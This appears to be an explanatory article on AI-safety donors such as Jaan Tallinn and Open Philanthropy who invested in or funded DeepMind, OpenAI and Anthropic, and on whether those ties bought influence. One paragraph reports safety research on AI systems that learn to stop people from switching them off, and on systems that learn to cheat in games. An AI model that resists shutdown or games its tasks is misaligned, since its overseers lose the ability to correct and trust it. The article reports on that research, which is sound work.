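# Safety philanthropists who also invested in frontier AI labs

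## Donors with shares in AI labs and the three reasons they give

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the internet calling service Skype, has warned since about 2010 that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity. He also owns shares in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, which began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83 a share, his holding was worth $15.6 billion, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, which draws on estimates by the magazine Forbes and puts the cost of the shares at about $60 million. Any valuation is an estimate because the exact size of the stake is not public, as Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* pointed out just before the listing. By 24 November the shares had traded below the offer price, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de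 la IA a amasar una fortuna*.

Several other large donors to AI safety have ties to *frontier labs*, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models (here DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic). Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, bought shares in Anthropic, as did firms belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI a grant that came with a board seat but no shares.

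An obvious objection is that these donors are paying for the race they warn about. Tallinn has shared this concern. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said Anthropic's creation was good news because the company cared about safety, but also "proliferation", since one more competitor might speed everyone up. ERR News noted in *WSJ: Estonian tech guru 'terrified' of AI yet set to make billions* that people who work on AI safety disagree about whether to join and finance the labs or stay out and support independent research. Donors who invest have given three defences: that a stake gives them influence over safety, that their money replaces money from people who would not care about it, and that the profits pay for safety work. All three depend on what the donors fund and what changes hands when somebody buys a share.

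### What the grants pay for

AI safety grants fund research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Typical recipients include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre and has given money to the institute, whose founder, the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote the essays that first persuaded him of the danger. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter asking labs to pause their largest experiments for six months.

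Tallinn is also one of the field's main donors. He says his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, exceeding his commitment of $42 million. He had set that commitment at 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, so his grant budget depended on the price of a volatile asset well before Anthropic's shares could trade. Ámbito puts his lifetime giving at more than $140 million, including donations for biosecurity and other catastrophic risks.

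Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the other big source of AI safety funding. The Associated Press (2026) describes it as a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. FTX's charitable arm also made AI safety grants until the exchange collapsed in late 2022. The people who fund this work, advise its funders or work at the labs form a small circle. More recently, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to OpenAI, appointed one of the company's co-founders to run a programme on "AI resilience" and hired its head of life sciences and health grants from Coefficient Giving.

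### How a lab raises money

A young lab spends heavily on staff and computing and has little or no revenue. It covers the gap by selling new shares in successive rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on. In each round, the company and a lead investor agree on a share price, which implies a valuation for the whole company, and other investors then buy on the same terms. Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A in 2021, which raised $124 million.

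Published valuations for that round differ. Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* gives $461 million, from the data firm PitchBook, while Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives $623 million. Part of the gap may arise because a valuation can leave out the new money ("pre-money") or include it ("post-money"). If PitchBook's figure is pre-money and Äripäev's is post-money, investors in the round bought about a fifth of the company by either figure.

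Individuals, some of them associated with effective altruism, dominated the early rounds, and no venture-capital firm led a round until 2023. Later rounds were far larger. The last one Singh covers, a Series H in May 2026, raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation. Singh counts more than 300 investors in all.

An investor can buy new shares from the company, which receives the money (a *primary purchase*), or existing shares from another holder, who receives it instead (a *secondary purchase*). Garfinkle (2026) describes both kinds of demand for Anthropic shares in the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave prospective investors 48 hours to say how much they wanted to invest. In the secondary market, buyers were prepared to wire hundreds of thousands of dollars to brokers without checking that the shares were real.

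Whether an investor buys new shares from a lab or existing shares from another holder matters a good deal ethically. FTX made a primary purchase in 2022, and Anthropic could spend the proceeds on researchers and chips. When FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the same shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion (*Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*, Entrepreneur), the money went to the estate. A secondary buyer still bears some responsibility, because strong demand for old shares helps a company sell new ones at a good price later, but this effect is indirect and probably much smaller.

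*Dilution* is the fall in a holder's percentage when the company issues new shares to others. Suppose a company has 100 shares and an investor owns 10 of them, or 10%. The company issues 25 new shares to other people. There are now 125, of which the new ones make up 20%, and the investor's 10 shares come to 8%. In general, a holder who starts with a fraction $s$ and buys nothing in a round where new shares end up as a fraction $n$ of the company is left with

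$$s' = s(1-n).$$

Dilution compounds over several rounds. Singh gives amounts and valuations for Anthropic's rounds from Series B to Series H. If those valuations include the new money, a 10% holder who sat out all seven rounds would have ended with about 5.2%. The true figure would be lower, since this calculation leaves out shares issued to employees and most of what Amazon and Google invested. Tallinn told Äripäev in 2025 that several rounds had considerably diluted the holding of Metaplanet, his investment firm. But Anthropic's valuation rose more than three-hundredfold between Series B and Series H, so an early investor's stake could grow enormously in value even as its percentage halved.

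### Seats, votes and the right to sell

A company's directors vote on appointing and dismissing its chief executive and on its largest decisions. An investor may negotiate for a seat on the board. A *board observer* may attend and speak at meetings but cannot vote. Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board. Semafor reports that he did not take a seat on Anthropic's board and instead argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, as someone who shared his worries. doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as an observer at Anthropic, but it is a copy of an encyclopedia article and fairly weak evidence.

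Shareholders usually vote too, chiefly to elect directors, but companies can issue shares with many votes or with none. FTX's Anthropic shares were *non-voting*, so they gave it a claim on the company's value but no say in its affairs. Anthropic's seven co-founders each have an economic stake of roughly 1.3% but jointly hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, according to Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*. Forbes estimates Tallinn's stake at 1.15%, close to that of each co-founder, but he has far less voting power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's board.

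A *lock-up* is a period after a stock market listing when earlier shareholders may not sell. Sloan reports lock-ups of up to six months for Anthropic's employees and up to a year for the co-founders, and Ámbito says that some holders with more than 0.5% also face restrictions of up to a year. Until a lock-up ends, most of an early investor's gain exists only on paper, so they can't spend it.

### The cases

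MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists Moskovitz personally as an investor. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports instead that he invested "through Open Philanthropy". The difference matters because, if that were true, the grantmaker itself would have held shares in a lab. The nonprofit Center for Emerging Risk Research, James McClave and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested in the round.

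| Donor | Lab | Year | Form of tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind | 2011 | Shares and a board seat |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | 2017 | Grant with a board seat |
| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic | 2021 and 2022 | Shares |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Anthropic | 2021 | Shares |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Anthropic | 2021 | Shares |
| Sam Bankman-Fried's firms | Anthropic | 2022 | Non-voting shares |

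### The three arguments

The **influence argument** is that a stake or a board seat lets a donor make a lab safer. Tallinn wrote in *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity* that he kept investing "in order to have a voice of concern from the inside". Good evidence would be a lab decision made because an investor pressed for it, ideally one that lost the lab money or time. A lab's good behaviour alone is weak evidence. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic had held back its chatbot to deal with safety concerns, but there is nothing in that account to show that an investor caused the delay. Refused requests and broken promises count against the argument, and Tallinn has described some himself. He took part in the talks that led DeepMind to secure the promise of an ethics board when Google bought it, and he concedes that the plan failed. He also said "Plan A failed" of his own strategy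 in 2023, after the labs he had backed declined to sign the pause letter.

The **replacement argument** is the claim that a safety-minded investor takes the place of one who would not care about safety, and so adds little new money. Tallinn told Semafor, "I want to displace money that doesn't care." Ámbito reports that before investing in Anthropic, he asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to look for offers from venture-capital funds, so that Tallinn would be taking another investor's place. The argument depends on what would have happened if the donor had not invested. A rival offer of similar size at a similar price would support it strongly. Signs that other investors had turned the lab down, or that the lab would have raised less or started later without the donor's money, would undermine it.

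The effect of an investment on Anthropic's funding depends partly on its date. In 2026, buyers were wiring money for shares they had not verified, so hardly anyone's purchase can have affected whether the company got funded. The effect of investing in the early rounds is harder to judge. Singh notes that several venture firms were more interested in OpenAI when Anthropic raised its Series C in 2023. This could mean that Anthropic had few alternatives, or that its founders had not been looking for such investors before then. An investor displaced by a donor also still has the money and may put it into a different lab.

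The **returns argument** is the claim that profits from lab shares will fund safety work that does more good than the investment did harm. The sums could be large by the field's standards. One percent of $15.6 billion is $156 million, about three times the grants Tallinn funded in 2024. Evidence for the argument would be money that a donor has already raised from lab shares and granted, early enough for the work to affect how AI develops. Promises are weaker evidence. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, but Sloan reports that the prospectus describes these pledges as revocable and not legally binding. A transfer to a *donor-advised fund*, a charitable account that takes irrevocable gifts and lets the donor recommend grants from them, would be stronger evidence, though the money may still sit unspent for years.

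Even if the grants are large, nobody has a good way to weigh the safety research they fund against a somewhat faster AI race. NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, reports that Tallinn did not expect his Anthropic investment to make money. If so, the returns argument may justify holding the shares now, but it doesn't explain why he bought them.

Donors tend to offer these arguments together, and ERR News reports that Tallinn's friends and colleagues attribute both the replacement and the returns arguments to him. But the influence and replacement arguments conflict. If a lab could have raised the same money from someone else the next week, the safety-minded investor has added little to the race, but also has little leverage from threatening to withhold the money. An investor whose money the lab badly needed could have bargained for real concessions, but would also be responsible for much of what the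 lab went on to do.

An investor whose money is easy to replace can still gain some influence over a lab by negotiating a board seat or other binding rights, or by having the founders' trust. But such a donor will struggle to get those rights, because a rival investor who doesn't ask for them is more attractive to the lab. The returns argument is more compatible with the replacement argument, because earning returns requires no leverage over the lab. It conflicts with the influence argument whenever making a lab safer means slowing it down, since a donor who succeeded in that would reduce the value of the shares meant to fund the grants.

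## DeepMind and its early safety-minded investors, 2010–2015

Jaan Tallinn had cashed in his Skype shares and was looking for something to do when, in 2007, he found an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity". It predicted that superintelligence (AI that outdoes people across a broad range of fields) would end human civilisation in less than thirty years. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written more than 1,000 articles and blog posts. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn wrote a program that collected them, put them in order and formatted them for his phone, and he spent most of a year reading them.

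Tallinn has said that the idea that most persuaded him was recursive self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. An AI system that is good enough at designing AI systems can design a better one, which can then do the same, and the process may run so fast that people lose the chance to switch it off. Tallinn pictured this as an accident inside a lab. In that case, the carefulness of the people running the lab matters a great deal, which helps explain why he later wanted a place inside one.

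Tallinn emailed Yudkowsky, and Semafor dates their first meeting to March 2009, at a restaurant near San Francisco airport. They talked for four hours. Tallinn then gave $5,000 to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford more than $310,000. In 2012 he also gave almost $200,000 to start the Cambridge centre. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, writes that the DeepMind investment first awakened Tallinn's fears, but this cannot be right because DeepMind did not exist until late 2010.

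A transcript from May 2011 records Tallinn's views at about the time he invested in DeepMind (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He was discussing whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who would later run Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei, who would later run Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn put the chance of "us dying" from a disaster with artificial general intelligence (AGI, a program that matches people at intellectual tasks generally) in double digits. He compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted the comparison because there might be no bomb, or a very different one, and the steps people associate with defusing it might set it off.

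Tallinn said that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of between two and five. When Amodei suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might produce insights that changed the whole picture, Tallinn said he would look instead to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups. DeepMind largely fits that description, though he did not name it. Two weeks later he asked Karnofsky by email whether groups with rival systems would not face "enormous strategic pressure" to make theirs the most powerful. Tallinn was therefore aware of the race problem in the same year that he bought shares in DeepMind.

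### The investors and their reasons

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Their stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Three months earlier, Hassabis had spoken at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who paid for the conference. DeepMind later raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel.

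In the 2011 conversation, Tallinn listed the summit among the Singularity Institute's valuable work because it spread the institute's ideas. The summit also introduced an AGI company to its largest early backer, so the people warning about AGI and the people financing it were mixing from the start.

Thiel invested in DeepMind and his foundation gave MIRI $1.6 million, but he probably should not count as a case of the influence argument. Popular Science takes the MIRI money as a sign that he shared Tallinn's worry. Hodson, however, reports that at the 2009 summit Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours, would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. He said the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline. This was a year before he met Hassabis, so he was not explaining his purchase of DeepMind shares,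 but the remark is hard to reconcile with wanting to make the company more cautious.

Tallinn's stake was smaller than many accounts imply. He has corrected the claim that he and Thiel funded DeepMind. His investment fund stayed out of the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. His stated aim of displacing investors who did not care about safety could apply only to the later rounds, because Thiel had already invested, and so small a stake could displace little other investment.

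Elon Musk's holding was also small. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* named a trust led by Musk among the minor shareholders, along with Tallinn and Founders Fund, Thiel's investment firm. Musk said in 2014, a few months after the sale, that he had invested to keep an eye on what was happening in AI and not to make a return. A shareholder may well get such information without changing anything the company does. In 2015, when he was no longer a DeepMind shareholder, he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research, about nine times the sum of the three amounts given above for Tallinn.

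Of these investors, only Tallinn is on record as having had a formal role at DeepMind. His Future of Life Institute biography describes him as a former "investor director" of the company. In British companies, this usually means a director whom the investors have a contractual right to name, though he owes his duties to the company, not to whoever named him. Such a director can read the board papers, question the founders and vote on board matters. He cannot outvote the other directors alone, and Tallinn's 1% of the shares gave him no further weight as a shareholder. The seat gave him regular opportunities to be heard, but his published accounts do not mention using it to block or delay any research.

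### The sale to Google and the promised ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. City AM reported a price of £400 million (about $660 million at the time), while Hodson gives $600 million. Tallinn's share would have been about £4 million. Hodson says that Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return, which on £1.4 million is a gain of £70 million. If that is right, Thiel's side received roughly 18% of the price, and City AM was wrong to call Founders Fund a small investor.

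This may be a modest early success for the returns argument. Tallinn's £4 million would have covered his known gifts to MIRI, Oxford and Cambridge several times over. But he had other money, most of it in cryptocurrency by 2020 according to Kahn, and nothing ties those grants to the DeepMind proceeds.

As part of the sale, Google promised to set up an ethics and safety board. Ten days later, Lin and Selinger (2014) wrote in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* that DeepMind had insisted on it. Three years after that, Tallinn said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that, to the best of his knowledge, Google's offer was not the highest, and DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee its future work, though he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations".

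This is hard to reconcile with his later essay, in which he counts himself among those who took part in the talks that produced the promise. Both accounts can be true if he helped decide what DeepMind should ask for and the founders then did the bargaining. Even so, he is a weak example of an investor director steering a lab from inside, because he did not know the details of the negotiations over the sale, which was the most important decision DeepMind made while he was involved.

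Very little is known about what the board then did. The public learned of the board only through a leak to the news site The Information. In January 2016 Hassabis told reporters that the board had convened, its discussions were confidential, and its purpose for the moment was mostly to educate its members. A year later DeepMind still refused to tell The Guardian who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had formally met.

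Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the case for such oversight, defended the silence. He argued that a board for long-term questions should be set up well rather than quickly. That is a fair reason to take time, but it does not explain why the members' names had to be secret. DeepMind showed that it could be more open when it set up a separate panel for its work with British hospitals. That panel's members were named, unpaid and free to speak publicly, and it had quarterly meetings and a planned annual statement.

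Hodson's 2019 article contains the best evidence that the 2014 promise had legal force. One person familiar with the deal told him that in the year before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. It placed control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, with a governing panel, the Ethics Board, and prevented Google from taking over the company's intellectual property on its own. A second source said that all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions. The claim rests on anonymous sources, but it is specific.

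The agreement also had gaps. It covered AGI, so it may not have applied to weaker systems that Google put into its products. There is also no agreed test for when AGI has arrived. The parties were Google and a company that Google was about to own outright. On Hodson's description, the selling shareholders got no continuing rights under the agreement, so Tallinn, Thiel and Musk could not have sued over a breach. That left only the founders, who now worked for Google, to insist that Google honor it.

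### The attempt at independence

The founders kept pushing for a separate legal structure for DeepMind, possibly one used by nonprofit groups, because they believed no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes The Wall Street Journal, reports that Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the negotiations were over. An ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, but senior Google executives would fill most of its seats, so it would not be the neutral board Tallinn had described.

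DeepMind's accounts suggest why Google could say no. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone and billed the rest of Alphabet, Google's parent company, only £54 million. It lost £282 million that year, according to Hodson. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone to cover similar losses every year, and no safety donor at the time gave away close to that much.

The little protection DeepMind had came mostly from people. Hodson lists its researchers' loyalty to Hassabis, the good publicity it earned Google with programs such as AlphaGo, and the sympathy of Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then Alphabet's chief executive. These gave DeepMind real bargaining power, since Google would rather have its researchers working at arm's length than lose them to Facebook, but such advantages weaken over time. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had already delayed by two years the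 date when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale. Page stepped down at the end of 2019.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, ending what remained of the separation. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as a step to keep Google from falling behind in the AI race and to speed up its progress. In August 2026 Hassabis, who had tried to protect DeepMind, stepped down as chief executive and became chairman of the unit (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). He also became Alphabet's chief scientist, so he keeps some influence.

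When The Guardian asked Tallinn in 2017 why ethics boards mattered, he gave an arms race in autonomous weapons as his example. Such weapons have since become a subject of dispute. The researcher Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026. By his own account, he had tried and failed to stop Google from agreeing to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons.

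### Did the investors make DeepMind safer?

The strongest evidence that the investors influenced DeepMind is its choice of buyer. If Tallinn's information is right, DeepMind turned down more money to get an ethics board, so it was presumably serious about having one. But it is hard to trace that decision to the investors. Legg had said publicly in 2011 that AI was the risk he worried about most this century, so at least one founder needed no persuading. The founders also had a reason unrelated to safety to want the agreement. According to Hodson, Hassabis had tried from the beginning to keep control of DeepMind. A contract that kept Google from controlling its most valuable technology served that aim. The founders might well have asked for the same thing without Tallinn on the board.

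There is better evidence that safety research took hold at DeepMind, and that people outside the company helped. Popular Science describes Stuart Armstrong's work on a "big red off button" for AI systems at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Tallinn was funding. A system trained to reach a goal may learn to stop anyone from pressing the button, since being switched off would prevent it from reaching the goal. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a DeepMind researcher, published a paper on how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. Meyer (2017) reported in *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break* that by December 2017 DeepMind was running simple games to test whether AI systems would learn to cheat.

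All of this happened after Google had bought out the investors. The influence argument depends on lasting effects of this kind, carried by people who worked at the lab, but in Armstrong's case the effect came through Tallinn's grants, not his shares. Tallinn could have paid for the Oxford research without owning any of DeepMind. His defenders can reply that his stake and board seat made him familiar to the founders, which made such collaborations easier. That is plausible but very hard to check.

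Tallinn seems to have become more doubtful about working through companies some years before he declared his strategy a failure. In 2018 he said that he now supported almost entirely nonprofits, because an organisation that pursues both profit and the good of the world has to trade one off against the other. Musk had by then taken a different approach, helping to found and fund OpenAI, a nonprofit lab that, according to Kahn, began as a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind.

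## The $30 million grant for a seat on OpenAI's board, 2015–2021

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email, which applies the replacement argument to a whole lab. Altman wanted to take Google's place, much as Tallinn wanted to take that of careless shareholders.

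A month later Altman proposed five people to govern the new lab, including Dustin Moskovitz, and Musk agreed, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). But OpenAI launched in December 2015 with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funded, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI and said that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board.

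The money was a gift to a nonprofit, which has no shares to sell. If OpenAI became valuable, the nonprofit would keep the gain, so financial returns could not be a reason for the grant. This also meant that Karnofsky, unlike a director representing an investor, could argue for slower progress without costing his own organisation money.

### Open Philanthropy's case for the grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for the grant, largely because of its size and unusual structure. It believed that a few labs outside universities and government were trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did), were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought such labs would be essential for giving safety researchers a good place to work, making their subject respectable and shaping policy discussions once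 transformative AI looked close. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted this description, and DeepMind already belonged to Google, so in practice only OpenAI had a board seat to offer.

Open Philanthropy then argued that being close to such a lab was worth more than paying for any particular line of research. It found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, and thought a close relationship would help it react to whatever happened. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy said it was willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect.

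The $10 million a year was general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy thought the money itself would probably do some good, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), careful study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

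Nothing on that list would have slowed OpenAI down, and good basic research might well have sped it up. The main possible harm of the grant was that $30 million of general support might bring dangerous AI closer, and Open Philanthropy did not discuss this in what it published. It may have considered the question privately, since it said that its full thinking on the size of the grant was too hard to communicate.

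Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the leading groups, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. For renewal, it would ask whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping to make it one. This test was lenient, because the grant could have passed even if OpenAI had behaved well entirely on its own.

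OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a partnership. It could have funded the safety research instead, with conditions on how OpenAI spent the money. That would have given it less say in the rest of the lab's work, but a much clearer record of what the $30 million bought.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties let readers discount the recommendation but did not remove the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had relied in large part on its technical advisors when it judged that OpenAI was one of the two leading labs, and it consulted them again about the grant. It did not name these advisors.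 If they included Amodei and Christiano, OpenAI employees helped assess a gift to their own employer.

Open Philanthropy could fairly answer that very few people in 2017 knew both the research and the risks well, and that most of them knew each other. The ties were also useful, because a new director with friends at OpenAI was more likely to be listened to. Open Philanthropy listed the existing informal relationships between the two staffs among its reasons to expect good communication.

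### Hoffman's dilemma

Some observers thought the seat was cheap, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else for the seat, most obviously an endorsement. In Hoffman's view, Open Philanthropy's grant told everyone who cared about AI risk that OpenAI was worth supporting. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

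Open Philanthropy's own practice offers some support for this. It gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute only $500,000 in 2016, mainly because it doubted the institute's research approach, but also because a large grant might signal a stronger endorsement than it meant to give. According to its note on the renewal, it later gave the institute another $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI. So Open Philanthropy knew that people took the size of its grants as a sign of how strongly it endorsed the recipients.

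Some commenters disagreed with Hoffman's post. One suggested that OpenAI valued Karnofsky's advice and would have given him the seat for free, but charged for it so that it could more easily turn away other organisations. She also asked why OpenAI needed an endorsement when it had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted. Another doubted that anyone saw the grant as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he worried that people a year later would see Open Philanthropy funding OpenAI alongside the older safety groups and mistake this for a consensus.

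A commenter raised a different objection, this time to the 3% figure. OpenAI might not yet have the money it had been pledged, so $30 million could be a large part of what it could actually spend. The commenter added that the grant might be a trial, with more to follow if the partnership worked. Hoffman replied that if the sum was large for OpenAI, then Open Philanthropy was substantially scaling up an organisation that he believed was making AI more dangerous. He thought there was a case against the donation whether or not it materially enlarged OpenAI.

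His critics had a good reply to the second half of this. If OpenAI raises the risk of catastrophe, funding it is a mistake at any price, so the cost of the seat is irrelevant. Someone who thinks OpenAI was better than whatever lab would have led in its place, as Open Philanthropy presumably did, can accept that the money mattered and be glad it did. The dilemma is most useful as a reminder that Open Philanthropy can't claim both that its grant was too small to speed OpenAI up and that the grant bought it a say in OpenAI.

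It is also weaker on what each side wanted. Hoffman described the deal as a price that OpenAI had set, but it was Open Philanthropy that had proposed the deal. OpenAI may well have welcomed the endorsement without seeking it.

### How much of OpenAI's money it was

The $1 billion figure was partly meant to impress. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever others did not. Emails from February 2016, summarised by The Verge, show a far smaller plan, in which Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year therefore matched Altman's share and was half of Musk's.

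Donors gave far less than $1 billion. In a later post on its structure, OpenAI (2024) put the cash donations it received at $137 million. It also received at least about $102 million in computing credits and discounts, mostly from Microsoft and Google. The grant's share of OpenAI's funding varies considerably depending on which total is used.

| Compared with | Grant money | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
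| The 2015 announcement | $30 million | $1 billion | 3% |
| All cash donations | $30 million | $137 million | 22% |
| Cash and computing credits | $30 million | At least $239 million | At most 13% |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2017 | $10 million | About $33 million | 30% |
| Funds raised in 2018 | $10 million | Just under $50 million | 20% |

The single-year rows assume that Open Philanthropy paid in equal yearly instalments from 2017. Cash is probably the fairest basis for comparison, because a lab can't pay salaries with computing credits. On that basis, the grant was about seven times as important to OpenAI as the 3% figure implied, and the commenter who distrusted the pledges was right.

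OpenAI was also short of money for much of the grant's term. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017. Altman testified at the trial of Musk's later lawsuit that this left the organisation on "a shoestring", with very little cash, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live blog of the trial. OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and got about half. Its major donors included Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Tallinn also gave, and OpenAI (2018) welcomed him as a new donor that February. Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Tallinn were therefore donating to OpenAI years before any of them could have owned shares in Anthropic.

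It is unclear what would have happened without the grant, and people debated the question on an online forum some years later. One defender of the grant, who had reviewed the 2016 correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would never have started at effectively zero, which is easy to accept because OpenAI already existed. The defender also argued that with less money, OpenAI would have had to raise funds again sooner and would have created its for-profit company earlier. On that view, the grant did not speed up AI development and may have slowed it. The defender added that Altman had not been desperate and had more or less invited Open Philanthropy to join in, with no hard feelings if it declined.

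Others in the discussion were not convinced. One asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had equally good offers that didn't require one. The defender answered that start-ups routinely give seats to their major early backers, and that it costs them little when relations are friendly. Another critic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to bring in serious investors. The chance of at least one such result after $n$ draws is

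$$P(n) = 1 - 0.99^{n}.$$

OpenAI would have had a 66% chance of a big success with the other $107 million of cash donations, and adding Open Philanthropy's $30 million raises this to 75%. The critic made up the odds for illustration, and actual research is not a series of identical bets, but the comparison shows how a fairly small donation can matter a great deal to a lab that hasn't yet had its big success. The same $30 million would add less to a richer lab's chances.

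The defender thought this was a bad model of how labs get funded, having served on the board of another AI lab, Vicarious, and watched it repeatedly raise money from investors who liked its story and saw modest progress. OpenAI would only have needed to find $30 million elsewhere, and it could have drawn on the founders' pledges.

Given the trial evidence, the claim that the grant had no effect on OpenAI's speed seems too strong. Musk, the largest donor, stopped paying in the year of the grant. OpenAI missed its 2018 target by half, so it seems unlikely that it could easily have replaced a fifth of its funds. But the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations when Musk withdrew, and someone might have rescued OpenAI again. The evidence is too uncertain to estimate how much OpenAI would have been delayed without the grant.

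Money may not have been the grant's largest effect. Another participant in these debates, who judged the grant worthwhile, argued that the people mattered more. Researchers worried about AI risk went to work at OpenAI, some perhaps because Open Philanthropy had vouched for it, and their talent may have sped up the field far more than $30 million could. This is also Hoffman's worry about endorsement. Most of those researchers, though, would probably have gone to OpenAI without the grant.

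### Karnofsky's term on the board

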